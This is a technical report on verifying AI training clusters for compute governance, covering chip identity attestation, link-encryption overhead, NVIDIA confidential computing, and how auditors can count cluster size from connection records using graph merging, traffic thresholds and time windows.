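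In the decentralised version, each guarantee processor looks up public keys in its own table rather than requesting them from an outside body. A table for a million chips would take up only 48 megabytes, with 16 bytes for each identity and 32 for each public key. The manufacturer would normally supply the table, but states that did not trust it could each monitor production and publish their own version. Third parties could then check that the tables agreed.

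In this version, the guarantee processors would still have lists of their chips' peers and could store them in a connection record, but an auditor would have to collect those lists later from equipment in the developer's possession. Central approval also reduces the number of public-key calculations. Petrie and Aarne think these calculations could become significant in very large clusters where every chip communicates directly with every other.

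### The cost of encrypting every link

Once a cluster is running, most of the cost comes from encrypting the data itself. Petrie and Aarne estimate this cost for NVIDIA's H100. The version of AES they consider, AES-256, puts data through 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. Calculating the authentication tag takes about half as many again, for a total of 75. The H100's NVLink ports can carry 900 gigabytes per second, and the chip can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The share of its computing power needed to encrypt all NVLink traffic is therefore:

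(900 × 10⁹ × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4 per cent

Petrie and Aarne put this at about 3 per cent. They make the same calculation for the chip's memory and for PCIe, which connects the chip to the server's main processor and network cards.

| Data to encrypt | Gigabytes per second | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe traffic | 128 | 0.5% |
| NVLink traffic | 900 | 3% |
| Memory traffic | 3,000 | 11% |

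(The printed formula for PCIe mistakenly repeats the memory figure of 3,000 gigabytes per second. The result of 0.5 per cent is correct for 128.)

These percentages are a rough guide to how much extra circuitry and energy encryption would need. The figure of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ applies to matrix multiplication, and the H100's matrix units cannot perform the operations AES uses, so the chip could not encrypt its NVLink traffic in software by giving up 3 per cent of its time. It would need dedicated encryption hardware, which is already common in network cards and solid-state drives, though usually at lower speeds.

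### Random authenticity checks

If the hardware cannot encrypt everything, chips could authenticate a random sample of their traffic. O'Gara and colleagues also mention occasional random challenges as a fallback for chips without link encryption, but expect the challenges to be less secure.

In Petrie and Aarne's version, two devices first use public-key cryptography to share a secret key and a random seed. They then divide the data into blocks and use the seed to choose which blocks carry a genuine authentication tag. After each genuine tag, the sender skips a random number of blocks between 0 and 2N, so on average about one block in N carries a genuine tag. The other blocks carry fake tags that look the same to an outsider. The receiver checks only some of the genuine tags, which saves more work and stops an attacker from using a spare device to find out which changes would go unnoticed.

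Suppose N is 1,000 and the receiver checks a tenth of the genuine tags, so that it verifies about one block in 10,000. The chance that an attacker can alter *k* blocks without detection is then roughly (1 − 1/10,000)ᵏ:

| Altered blocks | Chance of escaping detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 46,000 | 1% |

The method would thus be poor at catching a single forged message but good at catching an undeclared chip that poses as a declared one in a training run. If each block is 4 kilobytes, 46,000 blocks are about 190 megabytes, which an H100's NVLink ports can carry in less than a millisecond. The undeclared chip would have to send far more than that.

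Petrie and Aarne suggest always authenticating high-priority blocks, such as those that contain information about how much computation the chips have done, rather than leaving this to chance. Messages that chips use to identify themselves or send connection records could be treated the same way. The encryption hardware would also have to run constantly, because otherwise an attacker might be able to tell from its activity which blocks had genuine tags.

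The main disadvantage is that the data itself travels unencrypted, so an undeclared chip could read it without proving its identity. To contribute to the training, however, the chip would also have to send data. Petrie and Aarne add that partial checks make it much harder to work out how secure the whole system is.

### What NVIDIA's chips encrypt

The closest existing technology is NVIDIA's confidential computing, which protects a customer's data and code from the machine's owner. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, an isolated environment that the owner's software cannot read. NVIDIA introduced it with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

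Hopper does not encrypt NVLink traffic. In its multi-GPU mode, the operator assigns all eight GPUs in a server, and the four switches that connect them, to one virtual machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that this mode encrypts data passing between the main processor and the GPUs, but not data passing between GPUs. According to NVIDIA, attestation covers the configuration of both the GPUs and the switches. An auditor could therefore get evidence of which devices were in the group, but the messages between them would carry no proof of which device sent them.

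Blackwell, the next generation, can encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. The feature arrived some time after the chips, and NVIDIA's release notes (2025) still listed only single-GPU modes for Blackwell in August 2025. A customer later confirmed that the feature was working on servers with eight B200 GPUs and a newer driver, in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum titled *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* According to an earlier reply in the thread, Blackwell has dedicated hardware that encrypts NVLink data at close to the link's full speed.

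Measurements in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) support this. Verma and Drean, whose company Tinfoil sells confidential computing services, tested eight-GPU Hopper and Blackwell servers. With confidential mode on, large transfers between Blackwell GPUs kept 89 per cent of their normal bandwidth, and small exchanges took an extra 10 to 15 microseconds. The Hopper GPUs kept 94 per cent and took an extra 9 to 13 microseconds, even though they were not encrypting the data. Most of the delay must therefore come from something other than encryption. Verma and Drean think it comes from the setup work that NVIDIA's firmware does for each exchange.

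Full confidential mode slowed training more, by 18 to 32 per cent in the same tests, depending on the model, the hardware and the training method. Much of this slowdown is related to communication between the main processor and the GPUs, so a system that only checked the identity of peers might slow training less. NVIDIA reports throughput losses of only 1 to 7.5 per cent, but it measured a model answering requests, using software adapted to confidential mode.

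Blackwell's encryption covers only up to eight GPUs, and its inner workings are partly secret. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system, points to proprietary components and undocumented functions. An auditor who wanted to use the encryption as evidence of which chips had communicated would have to rely largely on NVIDIA's account of how it works.

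NVIDIA says its newer Vera Rubin platform extends the protection to a full 72-GPU rack, and VentureBeat reported that this includes encryption of the whole NVLink network. A cluster of 16,384 GPUs would need 228 such racks, and chips in different racks would have to identify each other over the scale-out network.

### Switches that add up data

Switches that add up gradients in transit, as in SHARP, make it harder for chips to identify each other. A switch cannot do ordinary addition on encrypted numbers, so if four chips send it their gradients, each chip's encrypted link has to end at the switch. The switch decrypts the four gradients, adds them and sends back the total. Each chip then uses data from the other three without having checked their identities.

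Petrie and Aarne would give the switch its own guarantee processor and treat it as another member of the cluster. The switch and each of the four chips would identify themselves to each other. The switch could then sign a list of the chips whose data it had combined. An auditor would also need evidence about the switch's firmware, because a compromised switch could add in gradients from other chips and leave those chips off the list.

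NVIDIA's Hopper generation treats the NVLink switches as trusted devices, so they can work on unencrypted data. Blackwell treats them as untrusted, which improves security but means they can no longer add the GPUs' data together in confidential mode. Verma and Drean explain that the GPUs must instead exchange encrypted data directly and do the addition themselves, using arrangements such as a ring.

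Blackwell's approach would give an auditor clearer records, since the peers would be the GPUs whose data was combined, but it would also increase traffic. In a ring of eight, each GPU sends 1.75 times the size of its gradient, while a GPU sends its gradient only once if a switch does the addition. The difference matters most in tensor parallelism and less in expert parallelism, which involves little addition.

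### Network cards and equipment from several makers

On the scale-out network, the network card often encrypts the data. Its key proves which card sent a message, but not which GPU the data came from. To identify the GPU, an auditor would also need proof of what the card was connected to inside the server.

Confidential computing does not yet solve this efficiently. Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that NVIDIA's version stops other companies' devices from reading GPU memory directly, and that NVIDIA might have to change this restriction for confidential computing to work well across several servers. Data can instead pass through the server's main processor, but this can be slow. In Verma and Drean's tests on Blackwell, transfers from the processor to a GPU reached at most about 15 gigabytes per second in confidential mode, while modern network cards can carry up to 100.

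A faster option uses two standards for PCIe devices, which Nertney and Mandakolathur describe for links between a GPU and the main processor. One encrypts the link and protects it from physical interference. The other lets a confidential virtual machine establish trust in the device and then exchange data with it directly. The processor, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must support both standards.

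Proving a chip's identity is also harder when the two devices come from different makers. Each device needs the public key of the other's manufacturer to check the other's certificate, and both have to support the same messages and encryption methods. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, describes the current attestation tools for processors, GPUs and network chips as a patchwork. He argues that governments cannot mandate such tools or write agreements about them without precise standards.

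Some of the necessary standards exist. SPDM gives devices from different makers a common way to identify themselves, and NVIDIA's networking documentation lists it in its glossary. UALink, an open alternative to NVLink, can connect up to 1,024 accelerators and can optionally encrypt and authenticate the traffic between them. Ultra Ethernet, a specification for AI and supercomputer networks, also has an optional security layer. Devices using that layer form groups that derive their keys from a shared secret, so a valid message is good evidence that the sender belongs to the group but weaker evidence of which member sent it.

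Even with common message formats, an auditor would still have to decide which manufacturers to trust. Google, for example, would be certifying the identities of its own chips. The auditor would need some independent check on production, such as the monitoring by several parties that Petrie and Aarne suggest for international agreements.

### What a verified identity leaves open

A chip that passes an identity check may not have done the work attributed to it. The check takes a fraction of a second and requires only the chip's private key. The chip could then relay gradients that other chips had calculated, and its signature on them would still be valid.

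Measurements of the chip's activity could help, but the security features that protect its data can limit them. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA turns off performance counters in full confidential mode because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. NVIDIA also restricts the server's remote-management system to anonymous information about the card's health. An auditor who relied on confidential mode to identify chips would therefore lose some of the readings that could show how hard the chips had worked.

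A certificate also doesn't show where a chip is. If an operator moved the chip to another country, it would still pass the same identity check with the same key. O'Gara and colleagues describe a way to estimate a chip's location by timing its answer to a challenge from a server in a known place. If the answer arrives within one millisecond over optical fibre, the chip can be at most about 100 kilometres away. Network delays can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. The test relies on the private key staying inside the chip, because a device near the server with a copy of the key could answer in its place.

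## Working out cluster membership and size from connection records

Even with genuine records from correctly identified chips, two auditors could count different numbers of chips, because "in the same cluster" has more than one meaning. It can mean that the chips are wired together, that they are permitted to communicate, that they exchange data, or that they contribute to the same model, so that each chip's work affects the final weights. A compute threshold concerns contribution, but connection records only show exchanges of data, so an auditor has to infer from those exchanges which chips contributed.

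### Four meanings of "in the same cluster"

Chips that are wired together may not be allowed to communicate, as when an operator divides an NVL72 rack into partitions. According to NVIDIA's *Running AI Workloads on Rack-Scale Supercomputers*, GPUs in different partitions of a rack have the same cluster UUID but different clique IDs. According to NVIDIA's manual for its NVLink switches, no communication path exists between partitions. But this applies only to NVLink. The Slurm scheduler can spread a large job over several partitions, and the GPUs would then exchange data over the scale-out network. An auditor who treated each clique as a cluster would undercount the chips in that job.

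Chips with permission to communicate may never do so. *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, a 2026 study of a shared GPU cluster, found that most jobs ran on a single GPU and that parallel jobs took up only 26 per cent of the allocated GPU time. The study presumes that the share is much higher in clusters dedicated to AI. Chips that are wired together may not communicate either. An operator may keep spare servers plugged into the network for weeks in case another one fails.

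Chips can also exchange large amounts of data without contributing to the same model. For example, when training ends, the developer may copy the model's full weights to hundreds of other chips, which run the model for customers but do not help train it.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, chips that run the model can contribute to its training by generating practice answers, which the developer scores and uses to adjust the weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a system, with separate groups of GPUs for training and for running the model. An auditor could find the same kind of connection between training chips and chips running the model in both cases, and would need to know whether the answers went back into training.

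Two chips can help train the same model without sharing a local network. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives GPT-4.5 as an example of a model that one company trained at many sites, and INTELLECT-1 as one that many contributors trained in different places.

Machines can help train the same model even if they aren't allowed to communicate directly with each other. NVIDIA's security guide for InfiniBand describes partitions with full and limited members, in which limited members can exchange data with full members but not with one another. In one of the guide's examples, a partition has one network card with full membership and two with limited membership. If the machines with the limited-member cards both sent gradients to the machine with the full-member card, all three could train one model.

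Operators already have tools that record how devices are wired and which ones may communicate. The InfiniBand guide describes a file that lists the device plugged into each switch port, which the network's management software can compare with the wiring it finds. The same software assigns the partitions that set which devices may communicate. An auditor could use the file and the partition assignments to check whether a recorded exchange was possible, but would need connection records to establish that it happened.

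### The communication graph and the merging procedure

A communication graph is drawn from connection records. Each chip is a point, and a line joins two chips if a record shows that they exchanged data. A connected group is a set of chips in which every chip can be reached from every other by following lines.

Engineers already draw such graphs on a small scale. *Snoopie* (Issa, Sasongko and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that shows each GPU as a point and the data moved between GPUs as lines, measured in bytes or number of transfers. The tool inserts extra instructions into a program to record when one GPU reads or writes another's memory. It is useful for finding faults, but its overhead ranged from 2 to 96 times even after the researchers reduced it, which makes it too slow to leave on during a long training run.

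To find the connected groups, an auditor can use a simple merging procedure:

1. Put every chip in a group of its own.
2. Take a connection record and look up the groups that its two chips belong to.
3. If the groups are different, join them. If both chips are already in the same group, change nothing.
4. Repeat until no records are left.

Programmers call this a disjoint-set algorithm, and Jiang and colleagues use it to find training jobs in real network traffic. The order of the records doesn't affect the result. Each join reduces the number of groups by one, so the final number of groups equals the number of chips minus the number of joins. If 100,000 chips have 40 peers each, the graph has two million lines, which an ordinary computer can process in seconds.

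The auditor has to follow chains of connection records because most chips in a job never exchange data directly. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen et al., 2025) explains that NVIDIA's communication software can arrange chips in trees as well as rings. It builds two trees over the same chips, and no chip has children in both. Each chip therefore has at most four peers, a parent and two children in one tree and a parent in the other, however many chips take part.

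### A job on 32 chips

Suppose a developer trains one model on four servers, A to D, each with eight chips. Tensor parallelism splits a full copy of the model across the eight chips in each server, so these chips communicate over NVLink. For data parallelism, chips in the same position in each server then combine their gradients over the scale-out network. Chip A1 forms a ring with B1, C1 and D1, chip A2 with B2, C2 and D2, and so on.

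An auditor with only the network records would group A1, B1, C1 and D1 together but find no connection from any of them to A2, and so would see eight separate groups of four chips. NVLink records from server A would show that A1 to A8 exchanged data with each other. Each of the eight groups contains one of these chips, so the groups would merge into one group of 32.

| Records used | Joins | Result |
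|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32 groups of one |
| Network only | 24 | Eight groups of four |
| NVLink only | 28 | Four groups of eight |
| Network and NVLink | 31 | One group of 32 |

The NVLink records of any one server would be enough to complete the group, although an auditor might want the others as a check.

Large training runs can follow the same pattern. Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues (2023), in *Rail-only*, calculated the traffic for GPT models with up to a trillion parameters on as many as 3,072 GPUs. More than 99 per cent of GPU pairs exchanged no data, and traffic between servers ran only between GPUs in the same position within their servers. For the largest run, on 384 servers of eight GPUs, someone using only network records would therefore see eight separate groups of 384 GPUs.

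Mixture-of-experts models produce a much denser graph, because any chip may need to send data to any other. If chips sent this data straight across the network, the network records alone would join all 32 chips in the example. But NVIDIA's software can first pass the data over NVLink to the chip in the same server whose position matches the destination's, before sending it to the other server. Data from A1 to B2 would then travel through A2, and the network records would again show eight separate groups of four chips.

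Jiang and colleagues use network switch records, which contain no NVLink traffic. To compensate, they merge groups that occupy exactly the same servers. This works in the example because every group of four has one chip in each server, but it would wrongly merge two separate jobs that each used half the chips in all four servers.

### Setting a volume threshold

Suppose the same 32 chips run two unrelated jobs. One uses servers A and B, and the other uses C and D. Each job trains a 10-billion-parameter model, and both save their work on the same storage server and report progress to the same monitoring server.

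At two bytes per number, each model's gradient is 20 gigabytes, or 2.5 gigabytes for each of the eight chips that share a copy of the model. To combine gradients, chips in the same position in a job's two servers send each other 2.5 gigabytes per training step. If a step takes ten seconds, that is 900 gigabytes an hour in each direction. In the trillion-parameter run that Wang and colleagues studied, pairs of GPUs exchanged about 300 gigabytes inside a server and 6 between servers. At the same 50-to-1 ratio, the NVLink traffic here would be 45,000 gigabytes an hour.

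Once an hour, each job also saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and other numbers needed to resume training. The checkpoint takes up about 140 gigabytes at 14 bytes per parameter, or roughly 9 gigabytes per chip. Finally, each chip sends the monitoring server a kilobyte every second.

| Connection | Gigabytes per hour |
|---|---|
| Two neighbouring chips in one server | 45,000 |
| Chips in the same position in a job's two servers | 900 |
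| A chip and the storage server | 9 |
| A chip and the monitoring server | 0.004 |

If the auditor counts every connection, however small, the shared servers connect the two jobs, and the merging procedure gives one group of 32 chips. If the auditor ignores connections below 100 gigabytes an hour, the procedure gives the correct result, two groups of 16. A threshold of 1,000 gigabytes an hour would be too high, because it would remove the links between servers and leave four groups of eight.

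A volume threshold lets the auditor keep shared storage and monitoring servers in the graph and count only their high-volume connections. Leaving these servers out because they are not accelerators would let a developer connect two halves of a training run by passing gradients through one of them. O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar way around limits on direct connections, in which chips send data through a server's main processor.

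Checkpoints can still cause mistakes. If each job saved one every five minutes, every chip would send the storage server about 105 gigabytes an hour, and a 100-gigabyte threshold would count the two jobs as one cluster. Data can pass from one job to the other through storage only if the second job reads it, so the auditor should use the separate totals for bytes sent and received to check how much each job reads as well as writes.

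The InfiniBand guide explains that a program called the subnet manager contacts every node on the network to discover and configure it. If the auditor included the subnet manager in the graph and counted any amount of traffic as a connection, all the jobs on the network would merge into one group. The subnet manager's control messages travel on a separate virtual lane, so the recording equipment could exclude them by type, whatever their volume.

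Heavy traffic inside servers would distort a threshold set as a share of each chip's traffic. According to *UB-Mesh* (2025), which describes a network design for AI data centres, parallelism other than tensor parallelism and the related sequence parallelism typically accounts for less than 2 per cent of training traffic. A rule that ignored any connection carrying under 5 per cent of a chip's data could therefore remove every connection between servers. Separate thresholds for NVLink and the scale-out network would avoid this.

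A threshold for each pair of chips can also miss traffic that is spread thinly. Two groups of 1,000 chips have a million pairs between them. If every pair stayed just below a threshold of 100 gigabytes an hour, the groups could exchange almost 100 petabytes an hour without any line appearing in the graph. This can happen without any attempt to cheat, because expert parallelism spreads traffic over many pairs for technical reasons. After forming groups, the auditor should add up all the traffic between each pair of groups and merge those with a large total.

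In reinforcement learning, the practice answers sent to the training chips may amount to little data. A million tokens take up about 4 megabytes at four bytes per token. The connection would probably still reach the 100-gigabyte threshold, because the training chips have to send new weights back, and one copy of a 10-billion-parameter model takes up 20 gigabytes. Five updates an hour to a single chip holding the whole model would be enough.

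No single threshold will suit every job. In the example, any threshold between about 10 and 900 gigabytes an hour works, but the range would be narrower for a small model or a job that saves frequent checkpoints. Low-communication training, in which groups of chips synchronise only occasionally, could leave no workable threshold.

### Choosing a time window

The merging procedure ignores when exchanges happened, so the auditor also has to choose how long a period to analyse at once. Suppose one job uses eight-chip servers A and B on Monday while another uses C and D. On Tuesday, new jobs use A with C and B with D. If the auditor merges both days' records, all 32 chips form one group, although no job used more than 16. Merging several weeks of records from a busy shared cluster could join almost every chip into one group.

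A recording window of a few seconds could fall between some jobs' exchanges and miss them entirely. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* describes one job whose NVLink traffic came in bursts about 10 and 60 seconds apart. Another had a repeating communication phase of about 17 minutes, with further bursts roughly once a minute.

An hour would be long enough for jobs like these. Hu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's software sets up its rings and trees when it creates a communication group and then reuses them. Many chips in a stable job should therefore keep the same peers from hour to hour.

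To follow a job over time, the auditor could find the connected groups for each hour and match them with those from the hour before. Two groups could count as the same job if they share more than half their chips. In the example, each of Tuesday's groups shares exactly half its chips with one of Monday's, so this rule would correctly treat each Tuesday group as a new job.

The rule would miss a developer who saved a checkpoint and resumed training on entirely different chips. Petrie and Aarne warn that a developer could describe the stages of one large run as several unrelated runs. The auditor would then need evidence of where each run's starting weights came from, as well as the hourly groups.

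### Counting replaced chips

If chip A3 fails halfway through the 32-chip job and a technician replaces it, the records for the whole run will contain 33 identities. The job never used more than 32 chips at once, so the cluster size is 32. The total of 33 may still be useful for checking the developer's inventory.

To calculate compute, the auditor should add up the time each chip spent in the group. A run on 16,384 chips for 54 days uses about 21.2 million chip-hours, whether the same chips work throughout or others take their place. If the developer replaced 300 chips during the run, multiplying all 16,684 chip identities by its full length would overstate the chip-hours by nearly 2 per cent.

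Replacing a network card can also inflate the count. InfiniBand identifies each node and port by a 64-bit number stored on the network device, so a new card would bring a new number even though the GPU behind it was the same. An auditor who counted network identities instead of chip identities would count that GPU twice.

### Turning a chip count into a capacity figure

Two groups with the same number of chips can have very different computing power. To compare them, the auditor needs to know each chip's model, which the manufacturer could include in its certificate. A group's capacity is the sum of its chips' top speeds, which depend on their models.

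*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty that would ban groups of chips above a certain capacity outside monitored facilities, expresses capacity in H100-equivalents. It puts 16 H100s at 15,824 trillion operations per second, or 989 trillion each. NVIDIA's older A100 has a top speed of 312 trillion, so it counts as about 0.32 of an H100. If the 32-chip group contained 16 chips of each kind, its capacity would be:

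(16 × 989) + (16 × 312) = 20,816 trillion operations per second

This equals about 21 H100-equivalents. A group of 32 H100s would have half as much capacity again.

The figures have to use the same number format. The figure of 989 trillion operations per second is for 16-bit numbers, and an H100 can perform about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. An auditor who used the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run could set the upper limit on its compute at about half the correct value.

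Adding up top speeds may also overstate what a mixed group can do. If every chip gets the same amount of work in each training step, the H100s must wait for the A100s, and the group runs no faster than 32 A100s would, at 9,984 trillion operations per second. This is less than half the total above. A developer can recover much of the difference by giving the faster chips more work, so the full sum is still the safer upper limit.

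The auditor converts capacity to compute by multiplying each chip's top speed by the time it spent in the group. In reinforcement learning, separate totals may be useful for the chips that adjust the weights and those that generate practice answers, since a rule might count only some of this work as training.

### A list of contributors that travels with the data

Petrie and Aarne propose that each chip's guarantee processor keep a list of all the chips whose work could have influenced its data, along with the number of operations each has performed. The processor sends this list ahead of any data that leaves the chip. The receiver adds any new chips to its own list. If a chip is already on the list, the receiver keeps the higher of the two operation counts.

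Keeping a separate count for each chip avoids counting the same work twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, the first would add the second chip's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate counts, it gets the correct total of 3,000.

Each entry needs about 28 bytes, so a list of 16,384 chips would take around 460 kilobytes. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 30 megabytes for a million chips, which they consider small compared with the gigabytes that chips typically exchange.

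These lists reflect contribution more closely than the communication graph does, because they follow the direction of the data. Chips that only receive a finished model would not appear on the training chips' lists. But the lists have no volume threshold, so if the two 16-chip jobs exchanged even one short message in each direction, each job's chips would begin to appear on the other's lists.

Restarts could also inflate the count. In Petrie and Aarne's design, a guarantee processor creates a new session number when its chip restarts at the beginning of a workload. If a job resumed from a checkpoint after a restart, the same chip could appear under two numbers. An auditor would need a way to match session numbers to permanent identities.

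### Disclosing the graph or only the size

A developer could give the auditor the whole communication graph, or have trusted hardware analyse the records and sign a statement of the group's size. A signed list of members would reveal more than the size but less than the whole graph.

| Disclosure | What the auditor can check | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Signed size | Who signed the figure, and that nobody has changed it since | Number of chips |
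| Signed list of members | Whether the developer declared every chip, and whether a chip appears in two groups | Which chips worked together |
| Whole graph | Whether the two ends of each exchange agree, and how the result changes with the threshold | Layout of the job and volume of traffic |

The graph lets the auditor repeat the merging procedure and look for mistakes. If the auditor receives only a signed statement of the size, they have to trust the software that calculated it. That statement would need to include at least the volume threshold, the time window and the number of chips of each model. In the example with two jobs, the same records gave groups of 32, 16 or 8 chips depending only on the threshold.

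A group's size also does not identify its chips. If a developer presented two certificates for groups of 16, the auditor could not tell whether they covered 32 chips or the same 16 twice. A list of each group's members would settle this without revealing how the chips divided the work.

Developers have good reason to keep the graph secret. A competitor could see from the records of the 32-chip job that tensor parallelism covered eight chips and that there were four copies of the model. Traffic volumes could also reveal a model's size. In the example with two jobs, someone who knew that a step took ten seconds could use the figure of 900 gigabytes an hour to calculate a gradient of 2.5 gigabytes per chip, and from that a model size of 10 billion parameters.

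More detailed records can show which kind of parallelism each pair of chips is using. Jiang and colleagues found that pipeline transfers between two chips were all the same size within a training step, while data-parallel transfers varied. They used this difference to correctly identify the kind of parallelism behind every communicating pair in five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, from one minute of network traffic. Hourly totals would hide the sizes of individual transfers, but the lines in the graph would still show much of the layout.

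Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping detailed logs on the developer's premises and opening them only after an incident. They also suggest giving regulators the logs after a delay, when the information is less valuable to competitors. With either approach, the developer could also sign a statement of the cluster's size that includes a hash of the connection graph. An auditor who later received the graph could confirm that the developer had not altered it since signing.

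## Telling one large job from many small ones

An operator can use 1,024 chips to train one model, or to train sixteen models on 64 chips each. Over the same period, the single model can receive sixteen times as much compute as each of the sixteen. Each chip sends almost the same amount of data in both cases, so to count the jobs, an auditor has to look at which chips exchanged data, and sometimes at when.

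### Why byte counts are not enough

In a ring all-reduce, N chips combine data of size M, such as a gradient. Each chip sends:

2 × (N − 1) ÷ N × M

As in the earlier four-chip example, each chip cuts its data into N pieces and sends one in each of 2(N − 1) rounds.

| | One job of 1,024 chips | Sixteen jobs of 64 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sent by each chip | 1.998 M | 1.969 M |
| Sent by all 1,024 chips | 2,046 M | 2,016 M |
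| Peers of each chip in the ring | 2 | 2 |
| Connected groups | 1 | 16 |

The sixteen small jobs send only 1.5 per cent less data in total. An auditor could easily miss a difference that small. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on training traffic, estimates that network protocols typically add a few per cent to large transfers between servers.

The training method makes a much bigger difference. To save memory, some developers split the weights among the data-parallel chips, which then have to collect the missing parts before each calculation. One such method, ZeRO-3, produces about 1.5 times the traffic of ordinary data parallelism, according to Avesani and colleagues. An auditor who didn't know the method could not infer the number of chips from the traffic.

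The duration of an all-reduce depends more on the number of chips. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) models it as the time needed to send the data plus a fixed delay for each of the 2(N − 1) rounds that N chips in a ring need. With a delay of 5 microseconds, the rounds would add about 10 milliseconds for 1,024 chips and 0.6 milliseconds for 64. But a busy network could slow a small job by just as much, and chips arranged in a tree need far fewer rounds. Inference, the running of finished models, uses the same ring and tree operations, so finding a ring doesn't prove that its chips are training a model.

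The identities of the peers are more useful. If the auditor applies the merging procedure to the connection records, the large job appears as one connected group and the small jobs appear as sixteen.

### Finding jobs in switch traffic

Jiang and colleagues have tried this kind of grouping on a working cluster. Their tool, LLMPrism, helps a cloud provider find out why customers' training runs slow down, and has been in use since October 2024. The provider can't look inside the customers' software, so the tool uses flow records from the network switches.

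LLMPrism forms groups, merges those that occupy the same servers, and then divides the traffic between each pair of chips into training steps. It then uses the sizes of the transfers within a step to tell pipeline links from data-parallel ones.

LLMPrism found 19 jobs in one minute of traffic on 2,880 GPUs, an average of about 150 GPUs per job. Jiang and colleagues checked this result by hand with users of the platform in their own organisation.

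In the separate test on five 1,024-GPU jobs, the tool's first pass labelled 96.00 per cent of links correctly, and a refinement step corrected the rest. This is possible because the labels on some links limit the possible labels on others. If chips A and B hold copies of the same part of a model, and so do B and C, then A and C do too, so a link between A and C can't be part of a pipeline.

Mistakes in these labels would not change the number of jobs, because both kinds of link count as connections. But an auditor could use the labels to check a developer's declaration. For example, if the developer declares a 1,024-chip job with tensor parallelism across eight chips, eight pipeline stages and 16 copies of the model, the auditor should find data-parallel groups of 16 chips and pipelines of eight.

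LLMPrism relies on three assumptions that may not hold in an audit. One is that chips communicate only with others in the same job. Shared storage can break this assumption, but it does so less often because many AI data centres have two networks. Avesani and colleagues explain that a "front-end" network carries training data, checkpoints and logs, while a "back-end" network carries the traffic between accelerators. Records from the back-end network alone would leave out most connections to shared servers.

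The tool also needs to know which chips are in which server, and it can count two jobs as one if they share the same servers. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that 83 per cent of training containers (isolated software environments, each running part of a job) on Alibaba's cloud use eight network cards, which is usually all the cards in a server. The other 17 per cent use fewer, so they may share a server with another job.

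Finally, LLMPrism assumes that nobody is disguising traffic. The tenants in the test had no reason to mislead a tool meant to speed up their work. A developer under audit might send meaningless data between unrelated jobs so that LLMPrism merged them all into one group. The developer could then claim that real traffic between two halves of a large run was also meaningless.

### What the timing of traffic can add

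SkeletonHunter, the system that Liu and colleagues built for Alibaba, relies more heavily on timing. It looks for faults on a network with more than 40,000 network cards and about 2,000 training jobs running at once, an average of around 20 cards per job. The system already has a list of the containers in each job, which shows which chips belong together, but it has to work out how the customer has divided up the model.

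SkeletonHunter measures each network card's traffic every second and analyses how often the bursts repeat. Cards that serve the same part in different copies of the model have similar patterns, so SkeletonHunter groups them. It looks for groups of nearly equal size and never puts two cards from one server in the same group. Small delays between the bursts then indicate the order of the pipeline stages. In an example with 512 GPUs, each card could have had 64 peers in other servers, but only nine of these connections were in use.

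The system found network failures with 98.2 per cent precision over six months, but this is only indirect evidence that it worked out the layouts correctly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the system can make mistakes when customers are debugging software or using a new kind of parallelism.

An auditor without a list of jobs would have a harder task, because two unrelated jobs that train the same model on the same number of chips would produce bursts at nearly the same rate. Over several hours, however, the two jobs' bursts would probably drift apart. If one job takes 30 seconds per step and the other takes 30.03, the second will be half a step behind after 500 steps, or a little over four hours. Chips in one job stay together because they have to wait for each other when they combine gradients. Zabreyko and colleagues mention that this drift destabilizes schemes that fit one job's bursts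 into another's pauses, even when the step times differ only slightly.

Hourly connection records are too coarse to show any of this. In the example of 100,000 chips with 40 peers each, one-second records would take up about 22 terabytes a day, compared with 6 gigabytes for hourly records. Keeping one-second records for just one minute in every hour would take up about 370 gigabytes a day and might be enough to detect the drift.

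### A prototype that measures traffic between servers

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, July 2026) measures how much data different workloads send between servers. It tests bandwidth limits that would let a developer run models but not train them. The results also help an auditor decide how much traffic should count as a connection.

The experiments ran on two servers from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 GPUs, connected by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A small program on each server reported the server's traffic, which was sampled every 15 seconds. The training jobs fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and a 3.7-billion-parameter version of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model. In the inference jobs, other models generated text, images and short videos.

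| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2 to 3 GB per second |
| Low-communication training (DiLoCo) | Bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 GB per second |
| Image generation | Up to about 700 KB per second |
| Text generation | About 10 KB per second |

Ordinary training sent at least 200,000 times as much data as text generation. Video generation involved less communication than image generation because the GPUs computed for longer between transfers.

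In the DiLoCo test, the two servers trained Llama 3.1 8B separately and synchronised only once every 500 steps. This cut the total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still flagged the run, because the bursts of traffic at each synchronisation were far above its alert level of 1 megabyte per second.

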